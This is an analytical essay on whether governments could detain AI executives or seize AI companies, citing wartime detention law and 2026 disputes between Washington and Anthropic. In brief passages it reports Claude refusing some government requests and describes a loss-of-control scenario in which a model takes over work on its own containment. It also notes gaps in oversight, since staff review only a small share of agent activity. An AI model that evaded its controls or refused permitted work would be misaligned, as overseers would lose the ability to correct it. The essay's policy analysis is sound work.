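If Holt had committed no crime, the government would need a power of preventive detention. *Detention without Trial in the Second World War* (Simpson, 1988) describes how Britain acquired one. Civil servants began planning it in 1937 and kept the plan secret because they feared Parliament would reject it in peacetime. It became law as Regulation 18B on September 1, 1939, two days before Britain declared war on Germany.

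The first version let the home secretary detain anyone if he was satisfied that public safety or the defense of the country required it. Members of Parliament rebelled. Herbert Morrison, a Labour politician who within a year would be home secretary and in charge of the detentions, complained that anyone the home secretary disliked could be "hanged, drawn and quartered" with almost no chance to defend himself. In November the government rewrote the regulation so that the home secretary needed "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile origins or associations, or had recently been involved in acts that endangered the country, and that it was therefore necessary to control him.

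MI5, the domestic security service, had expected to need about 50 detentions. By the end of April 1940, Sir John Anderson, Morrison's predecessor, was holding only 58 people. Then Germany overran Western Europe, and many people in Britain believed that a "Fifth Column" of traitors had helped the Germans. On May 22 the cabinet decided to cripple the British Union, Sir Oswald Mosley's fascist party, by locking up its leaders. The party was legal and the regulation did not cover mere membership, so ministers amended the regulation the same day. Police arrested Mosley on May 23 and later detained about 700 active members. The government did not ban the party until July.

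Anderson made 826 orders in June alone. Simpson, in *Rhetoric, Reality, and Regulation 18B*, calculates that considering each one for ten minutes would have taken Anderson 137 hours. The number of people in custody peaked at 1,428 in August 1940, then fell to 486 by the end of 1942 and 65 by the end of 1944. The government released Mosley in November 1943, officially because of his health, and many people protested.

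Detainees could take their objections to an advisory committee, chaired for most of this time by the barrister Norman Birkett. The committee did not let lawyers appear for them, and it relied on a statement from MI5 that they never saw. Birkett wrote that it resolved any remaining doubt "in favour of the country and against the individual". Even so, it helped detainees far more than the courts did. By the end of January 1941, home secretaries had accepted 582 of its recommendations for release but had kept 75 people in custody against its advice.

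Some of the evidence was wrong. MI5 accused Ben Greene, a Quaker pacifist, of what amounted to treason, partly on the word of an undercover agent. Greene's solicitor got the agent to retract his story, and the Home Office authorized Greene's release in January 1942, more than a year and a half after his arrest.

Robert Liversidge's case is closer to that of an AI executive, because the committee was worried about what he knew. He was a businessman who had become an intelligence officer in the Royal Air Force after lying about his birthplace and parents. Simpson thinks Liversidge feared that the air force would turn away the son of a Russian rabbi. Anderson detained him in May 1940 for "hostile associations". The committee found this ground "really difficult to substantiate" and saw no reason to think he was disloyal. It still recommended holding him because he knew military secrets, though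 it noted that they would become less sensitive with time. American officials later restricted Qian Xuesen for a similar reason.

Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and demanded to know the grounds for his detention. The House of Lords ruled against him by four votes to one in *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941). The majority held that a home secretary acting in good faith needed only to believe that he had reasonable cause.

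Lord Atkin dissented. He said the question was whether the words "if a man has" could mean "if a man thinks he has", and he was sure they could not. He accused judges who read the regulation that way of being "more executive minded than the executive". Green (2021) reports in *In this country, amid the clash of arms* that the other law lords shunned him, and that one of them wrote to The Times to complain about his language. But in a 1942 debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Defence Regulation 18B*, one member said that practically everyone in the House had understood the revised wording as Atkin did.

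Later judges mostly sided with Atkin. In 1979 Lord Diplock said the majority had been wrong, though "perhaps, excusably" so at the time. Australia's highest court has adopted Atkin's reasoning, while courts in Singapore and Malaysia have generally followed the majority.

Simpson is less impressed by the dissent. Atkin would still have let the home secretary withhold confidential information, so a judge could rarely have tested his reasons. Simpson guesses that fewer than ten detainees would have won under Atkin's rule. The one who did win, Captain Charles Budd, won because of faulty paperwork, and Morrison then signed a new detention order. The evidence against Holt would probably consist of intelligence reports and secret test results, and a judge who could not see them would be just as unable to test the reasons for the detention.

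### American limits

The United States confined far more of its own citizens than Britain did. By October 1942 it was holding about 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry in camps, according to Simpson, and more than 65,000 of them were citizens. The government did not try to show that any particular person was dangerous.

An American prisoner's main protection is habeas corpus, a court order that forces the jailer to justify the detention. The Constitution allows the government to suspend it only during a rebellion or invasion, and only if public safety requires it. A dangerous model in a Vantry data centre is neither, although a government might argue otherwise if a foreign state or an armed group was using the model to attack the country.

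Even a suspension of habeas corpus has limits. In 1864 the Army arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer accused of conspiring to help the Confederacy, and a military commission sentenced him to hang. Congress had authorized President Lincoln to suspend habeas corpus, but in 1866, a year after the Civil War ended, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ex parte Milligan* that the military could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open.

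Mitsuye Endo, a California state employee, also waited until the danger had passed. The government admitted that she was loyal, and in *Ex parte Endo* (1944) the Court ruled unanimously that neither Congress nor the president had authorized detaining a loyal citizen. Officials had announced the end of mass exclusion the day before. Endo could have left the camp earlier if she had agreed to stay away from California. The Court did not decide whether Congress could constitutionally have authorized her detention. On the same day, in *Korematsu v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a man who had refused to leave his home area. By Simpson's count, Endo was the only American to win her freedom this way, and the number in Britain was also one.

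The Non-Detention Act of 1971 forbids the federal government to imprison or detain a citizen except under an act of Congress. It also repealed a 1950 law that had allowed the government to detain suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency. A president who detained Holt on his own authority would therefore be defying Congress and would fall into the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power.

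However, the act of Congress can be quite general. After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized military force against those responsible, without mentioning detention. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) the Supreme Court accepted this as authority to hold an American captured in Afghanistan, but ruled that he could challenge the factual basis for his detention before a neutral decision-maker. The military also held José Padilla, a citizen arrested at a Chicago airport, for about three and a half years without trial. The government moved him to the civilian courts before the Supreme Court ruled on whether his military detention was legal.

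Congress has passed no similar law for AI. It could pass a general law on preventive detention, which courts would examine closely. It could not order Holt's imprisonment by name, because the Constitution bans laws that punish a particular person without trial. The Non-Detention Act protects only citizens, so a foreign founder or engineer would have weaker protection, as Qian did.

### The Belmarsh ruling

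Britain returned to preventive detention in 2001 with a law that let the home secretary hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if he could not deport them. The law conflicted with the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights, so the government declared an emergency threatening the life of the nation and opted out of that right.

In December 2004 the law lords ruled against the government by eight votes to one in the Belmarsh case, named after the London prison that held several of the detainees. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but they found the detentions discriminatory and out of proportion to it. Some equally dangerous British suspects remained free, so the government could hardly claim that it had to detain the foreign ones.

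The ruling did not free anyone, because British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. But in March 2005 Parliament replaced the law with control orders, which imposed curfews and limits on who a suspect could meet or call. A minister who detained Holt while the heads of rival companies kept building similar models would face a similar objection.

Other democracies allow more. India's constitution expressly permits preventive detention, even in peacetime, and its National Security Act of 1980 allows it for up to a year.

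### The moral argument for detention

Detaining Holt could be legal and still be wrong, or illegal and arguably right. The moral argument for it has four premises.

1. Vantry's next model would cause vast and irreversible harm.
2. Holt is able to bring that harm about.
3. Confining her would prevent it.
4. Nothing milder would.

If all four were true, the argument for detaining her would be hard to resist. A government that left her free would spare one person some months of confinement and let countless others die. The argument would not depend on her being guilty of anything. Countries already quarantine people with dangerous infections without blaming them.

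The irreversibility in the first premise matters because it rules out the usual alternative of waiting for a crime and punishing it. But the premise is a forecast that experts would dispute, and no test could settle it the way a blood test settles whether a patient is infected. Even with stakes this high, a small probability is not enough to justify detention, because the same reasoning would let a minister detain Holt's engineers, her investors and the people who design her chips. In 1940 British ministers also believed that the country's survival was at stake, and the Fifth Column they feared turned out to be a myth.

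Holt's control over the outcome depends on her position. A founder with most of the votes can order a training run that her board opposes, while a hired chief executive may be carrying out a decision she could not reverse. If the harm came from criminals misusing the model, or from the model itself, she would have contributed to it, but indirectly.

The third premise is the weakest, since an AI company employs thousands of people and has competitors. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Within days, nearly all the staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board took him back. If he had stayed away, the work would probably have continued at one company or the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, likewise argues that Google would replace the head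 of Google DeepMind if he tried to shut the lab down. He adds that if one company closed, its researchers would go to others.

Mass detention can cripple an organization, as it did the British Union. But the government had to detain hundreds of people, and no rival party was waiting to recruit the rest. A government trying to stop frontier AI this way would have to detain the leading staff of several companies, some of them in other countries.

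Confining one person makes more sense when she is about to do something that only she can do. Suppose Holt has the only key to a dangerous model and plans to publish the weights tonight. Holding her until morning, while engineers secure the files, might prevent the harm. Under the fourth premise, officials must still consider cutting off the data centre, getting a court order or removing her from management. A government that can arrest Holt can usually switch off her computers. The Farm Hall case suggests that confinement is also a poor way to keep what she knows from spreading.

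The argument therefore supports, at most, a short detention to stop a specific act, with a quick hearing before a judge and compensation if the officials were wrong. It gives little support to holding an executive for months because her company is dangerous.

### Punishment after a disaster

In *Holly's basilisk*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, warns AI leaders that they may later face trial. She imagines a disaster that kills many people but leaves enough survivors to stop the technology, and she expects the public to then demand punishment, perhaps at "the Berkeley trials". In her view, the companies have been creating evidence against themselves by describing the danger while pressing ahead and by weakening their safety commitments. She does not think arguing that a competitor would have built the same thing will help them.

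The obvious defense is that none of this was illegal. Under a long-standing principle, there can be no crime without a law, since people cannot obey a rule that does not yet exist. Elmore replies that defendants at the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders used the same defense and were still punished for crimes against humanity, a charge with no precedent.

The charge at Nuremberg was new in 1945, but murder was already a crime everywhere, and the defendants could not have thought mass killing was innocent. Governments today permit AI development and often encourage it, which weakens the comparison. The US Constitution also bars Congress and the states from passing retroactive criminal laws. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule, with an exception for acts that were already criminal under generally recognized principles of law. Prosecutors would struggle to show that training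 a model was such an act.

Prosecutors could use older laws instead. If Holt had ignored clear warnings and people died, a charge of manslaughter or reckless endangerment would not be retroactive, though prosecutors would have to prove that her decisions caused the deaths. After an explosion killed 29 workers at a West Virginia coal mine in 2010, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the mining company's former chief executive, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he received a year in prison. Prosecutors could bring that charge because the standards existed before the explosion. Anyone who wants to hold AI executives responsible for a future disaster would do better to get such standards into law now.

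Elmore's warning might persuade some leaders to stop early. It could also give an executive a reason to hide a serious accident that has already happened.

### Lawful force and private violence

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Yudkowsky argued that only lawful state force could stop superhuman AI. He wants an international treaty that would gather specialized AI chips into a limited number of supervised data centres. States would enforce the treaty, as a last resort by destroying an illegal data centre with conventional weapons.

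His case depends on the difference between legal force and private violence. Under a good law, people know in advance what will lead to force against them and can avoid it, whereas private violence comes from sources that nobody can list or predict. He wants Altman to fear only the law, and he wants the law to forbid everyone equally from building superintelligence.

Yudkowsky also argues that private violence would fail, because a ban has to apply everywhere to save anyone, and that such violence would turn the public against the people warning about the danger. He answers the suggestion that sufficiently desperate people must resort to violence by saying that killing puppies does not cure a child's cancer, however certain the diagnosis.

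One objection is that opposing violence because it is ineffective seems to permit it for anyone who believes it would work. Yudkowsky rejects that conclusion and has long held that people should not trust themselves to decide when good ends justify terrible means. Another objection is that state force is not always predictable. Ben Greene could not have avoided detention by obeying the law, because MI5 acted on a false report.

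Preventive detention is a poor kind of state force by Yudkowsky's own standard. If a law banned training above a certain scale and punished violations with prison, Holt would know how to stay free, but she would have no way to avoid being confined because officials feared her next decision.

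## How far has the US government gone against AI companies?

The US government has taken its harshest measures against an AI company in its dealings with Anthropic. It has shut Anthropic out of military work, made it withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and threatened to use emergency powers against it. No public report up to early December 2026 describes officials seizing an American AI company or detaining anyone who runs one.

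| Date in 2026 | Measure | Power | What the company lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Threat to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits | Defense Production Act, never invoked | Nothing directly |
| February 27 | Order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | A presidential post that cited no statute | Business with several agencies, until a court stepped in on March 26 |
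| March 3 | Designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | Two procurement laws | Pentagon work, including work through contractors |
| June 2 | Request to submit new models for review before release | Executive order, voluntary | Nothing compulsory |
| June 12 | Restrictions on two Anthropic models | Export controls | Most or all use of both models until July 1 |
| June | Request to OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | A request | A full public launch, for a time |
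| December | Reported request to pause cryptography research | A request | The companies announced no pause |

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. These limits existed only in the contract, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

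In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the limits. *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*, by Copp and Duncan, reports that a senior defense official told the Washington Post the Pentagon would use the act on Anthropic "regardless of if they want to or not".

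Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gave two reasons for the company's refusal. Anthropic did not think current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it considered mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights. It added that, as far as it knew, the two limits had never affected a government mission.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, so the dispute was mostly about who decides. Hegseth told Amodei that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later said in a court declaration that its leaders had wanted officials to call for permission in real time before making an exception to either limit. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that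 officials who answer to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

The government had used the DPA on AI companies before, but only to get information. In 2023 President Biden used it to require them to share safety test results, and Trump later repealed that order. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. By February 26 the Pentagon's spokesman was threatening only to end the partnership and designate the company. Legal doubts may explain the change, but Hegseth had also told Amodei that he had many other suppliers.

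Amodei refused publicly that day. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. This arguably threatened Anthropic's executives as well as the company, but he named no crime, and no charges have been reported.

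Hegseth then announced on social media that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are major Pentagon contractors, and they also supply Anthropic's computing power. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that if the two companies had obeyed literally, Anthropic would have lost the computers it needs to operate. It adds that Congress had to pass a law to impose comparable restrictions on users of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

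### The supply-chain designation

Two laws allow officials to exclude a supplier if someone could use its products to sabotage or disrupt government computer systems. Before 2026, officials had publicly used these powers only once, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. On March 3, Hegseth used both against Anthropic. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

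In a four-page memo supporting the designation, Michael wrote that the military would have to run a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. But on March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

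Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that American forces still used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban. On March 5, Amodei (2026) offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with help from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition required.

Anthropic told the California court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By its own estimate, the company would lose several billion dollars in 2026 revenue under the full set of restrictions, but a court blocked part of them within a month.

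This does not seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic went public on November 19, raising $81.3 billion, and its shares rose 17% on the first day, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

### Two rulings on the same dispute

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and one of the designations on March 26. On August 27 she ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

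The designation Lin reviewed rested on section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and had conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

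Anthropic lost its claim that Trump lacked the power to tell every agency to stop using its products. The company had cited the steel seizure case, but Lin ruled that it had not shown that he lacked this power. Truman had taken privately owned mills, whereas Trump was deciding what the government would use. A president trying to pressure an AI company probably has more legal room to stop buying from it than to seize it, provided he is not punishing it for speech.

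The federal appeals court in Washington heard the other case, and in April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon, two to one.

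The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motives. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

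Much of the disagreement about the danger is over whether Anthropic could change Claude after delivering it. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that a delivered model cannot change by itself. Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the Pentagon would test before using. The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. At least some of these requests came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had since dealt with the problem.

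The wording of the two laws explains why one designation fell and the other survived. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But the courts differed over motive. Lin found that officials acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while Katsas found that they acted because the company refused a contract term. The evidence favors Lin's view, since Hegseth and Trump both attacked the company's ideology when they announced the measures. Still, the Pentagon might well have dropped a supplier that quietly refused the same term.

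Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that contractors would now have to agree to the defense secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress had intended this. In her view, Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, while Anthropic was an American company that had built its restrictions openly.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had changed a law about hostile foreign actors so that it could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later,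 Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court takes the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

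### Two models withdrawn

While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a risk, other officials wanted its newest model. In April the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei talked with senior White House officials about working together on it. News reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using the model.

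On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Compliance was voluntary, and Trump had abandoned a reportedly stronger order a few weeks earlier (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, placing export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It cited national security risks, and the company disabled both models. On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

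The export rule also cut off customers in the United States. Use by a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so a company that can't reliably check its users' nationality may have to switch a model off for everyone. The rule therefore worked much like a shutdown order, which Congress has not given the president a general power to issue.

The government also got lasting commitments from Anthropic in return for lifting the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of "future models", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Dutch minister in the Nexperia case had also given up control as part of a settlement, but got no comparable promise about the company's next product.

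At the government's request, but without a formal order, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

### The cryptography request

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

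On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI responded in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

This request resembles the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules more than any factory seizure, because officials worried that knowledge might spread. It also has the same weakness as detaining scientists. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research.

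### Proposals for public shareholdings

The Trump administration has often taken stakes in companies. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of Intel, and by June 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the government had stakes in roughly 20 companies. Some of these stakes are "golden" shares, which typically let the holder veto certain decisions.

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of making Americans partners "in this revolution". The idea had come partly from the industry. Lichtenberg reports that Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months. According to news reports, OpenAI proposed a 5% stake, which would give the public a share of any profits but little say in how the company is run.

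Senator Sanders's proposed 50% stock tax, announced three days before Trump's remarks, was meant to give the public a say as well. The shares would go into a public fund with voting rights and board seats, and the fund would pay dividends to Americans. At Anthropic, the special voting rights of the founders and the trust would still limit the fund's influence.

The proposals split the president's camp. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that nationalization would speed up a merging of corporations and government that was already under way. Trump endorsed public stakes a few hours later. Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, said he had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". He was warning them to be more careful about boasting of layoffs, so the prediction was partly meant to get their attention.

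Lichtenberg also calls such a stake closer to a bailout and questions whether the public would gain much from it, since OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. If an AI company ran out of money, the state might acquire it through a rescue, as Germany did with its gas importers.

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, mentions nationalization, but a draft gives officials no power to seize anything.

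### The call to seize SpaceX

The most direct demand for a seizure came a year earlier, in a dispute unrelated to AI. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who owns much of the rocket company SpaceX, fell out publicly with Trump over a tax and spending bill. Trump suggested canceling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would stop operating Dragon, the spacecraft NASA uses to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours.

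Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, said on his show that Trump should seize SpaceX that same night under the Defense Production Act. He also wanted the government to investigate Musk's immigration status and deport him. The government did none of this, and the act no longer lets a president requisition a company. But Bannon's demands targeted both the business and its owner, and he made them as soon as Musk threatened to withhold something the government needed. SpaceX has since merged with xAI, so a similar quarrel could now involve a frontier AI developer.

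### Why the government stopped short of seizure

So far these measures have worked mainly as a substitute for seizure. Exclusion let the Pentagon drop a supplier it disliked without running the company or paying its owners. Export controls gave officials influence over Anthropic's future releases, which they might not have gained by occupying a data centre. The courts have also tolerated some of these lighter methods, which gives a president less reason to try a heavier one.

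Endrias and Rozenshtein read the February measures differently, as "something closer to the beginning of a partial nationalization". They argue that officials wanted to seize the technology or, failing that, to destroy the company so that no other developer would dare to negotiate. This overstates the attempt to seize Claude, since the Pentagon dropped the DPA threat before the deadline and was still exchanging contract drafts a week later. Their claim about intimidation is better supported. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and Anthropic made the same point about American companies in its October petition, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona 2026).

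The government's restraint probably depended on having other suppliers. OpenAI announced a contract for classified work within about a day of the ban, and said the contract included limits much like Anthropic's. The Army had no such alternative at Air Associates in 1941, so it seized the plant. If one AI developer moved far ahead of the rest and refused a military demand, dropping that developer would hurt the Pentagon more than the company.

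The lighter measures could also create the conditions for a seizure. Most American wartime seizures followed a labor dispute or a refused order, and until June 2026 Anthropic had only turned down contract terms. It has now made promises to the Commerce Department about models it has not yet built. If it released one over the government's objections, officials could accuse it of breaking those promises, and they would already have tried the lighter measures.

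## Would the danger from advanced AI justify a takeover?

The danger from advanced AI could justify temporarily taking control of a data centre, if a company was about to cause a catastrophe and had ignored an order to stop. Permanent ownership is much harder to justify, because a government might misuse the technology or develop it faster than the company. People who support a takeover make three separate arguments, about safety, private power and public benefit, and any one could be right even if the others were wrong.

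### The safety argument

1. A company is about to cause a catastrophe.
2. The government could prevent it by taking the company over.
3. Milder orders would fail.

Conclusion: the government should take the company over.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, describe how such a crisis might begin. In their scenario, an American company's newest model makes AI research ten times faster. The company's safety team asks for a slowdown, but its leaders refuse because they fear a less careful competitor. The model soon does most of the research, including work on the controls meant to contain it, and within a few days or months nobody at the company can manage it. Wasil and colleagues want officials who spot the warning signs to halt development of the model, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts, all within 48 hours. They then speculate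 that the United States would probably nationalize AI development.

This is early work, and only the last step requires the government to own anything. Two bills from 2026 are more specific about who could order a halt and for how long. They are the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on AI oversight described in a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

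| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control or at least 10 deaths |
| Length | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | No stated limit |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Probably not covered |
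| Company's remedy | A fast hearing, then federal court | A petition within 48 hours, which does not suspend the order, or a federal appeals court |
| Maximum fine | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

Neither bill had become law by late November. The Kill Switch bill was still in committee, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were revising that bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

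Other proposals would slow the whole industry. Amodei wants Congress to stop developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones, The Business Times reports. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Owners would keep their companies under all these measures, so supporters of seizure have to explain why none of the measures would be enough.

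One possible reason for a takeover is that officials might find out about a danger too late. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that AI agents now do much of the research at leading companies and check most of each other's work. By its calculation, Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, out of perhaps 50 to 100 million. In one incident at OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged a problem within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. Companies report such incidents voluntarily and in their own ways, so the government may not know when to issue an emergency order.

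But running an AI company takes more knowledge than ordering it to pause, so officials who don't know enough to order a pause don't know enough to take over. Pistillo and colleagues recommend a common reporting standard, which would help the government whatever it decided to do.

Officials might also know about a problem but lack the power to act. The FRONTIER Act would make companies report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but officials could issue an emergency order only if there were a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes this gap. Congress could close it by lowering the threshold, without giving anyone the power to seize a company.

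A company might also disobey and pay the fine if it expected its next model to earn far more. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year. Investors would also have reasons to resist a long pause. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*.

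The evidence so far suggests that a company will obey government orders, at least if it wants good relations with Washington. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 after the Commerce Department restricted them. In November it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks without any order, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That voluntary delay is weak evidence about how a company would respond to an order to stop for two years, but nobody has yet shown that a leading American developer would defy a lawful order to stop.

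Suppose officials order Vantry to halt a dangerous training run, Mara Holt refuses, and inspectors confirm that the run is continuing. Officials would then have a strong moral case for entering the data centre, cutting the power and guarding the weights. They would not need to own Vantry to do this, and they could give the building back once the danger had passed. If the model had already copied itself elsewhere, owning Vantry would not help much.

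To justify permanent ownership, the government would also have to show that no private company could ever handle the technology safely. Wasil and colleagues suggest this when they say that the civilian sector could not cope with competition and the difficulty of protecting the weights. If they are right, taking over Vantry alone would achieve little, because its competitors would have the same problem. The government would have to take over all the developers or ban them all from building such models.

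Congress could make a seizure harder to justify legally by giving officials a milder power. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's emergency order would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. If the act passed, a president who seized a company on that ground would be acting against the will of Congress, which would put him in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power.

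### The argument from private power

1. The head of an AI company will soon have power that rivals the state's.
2. Nobody in a democracy should have such power without answering to the public.
3. Only a government takeover would make that person, or whoever replaces her, answer to the public.

Conclusion: the government should take the company over.

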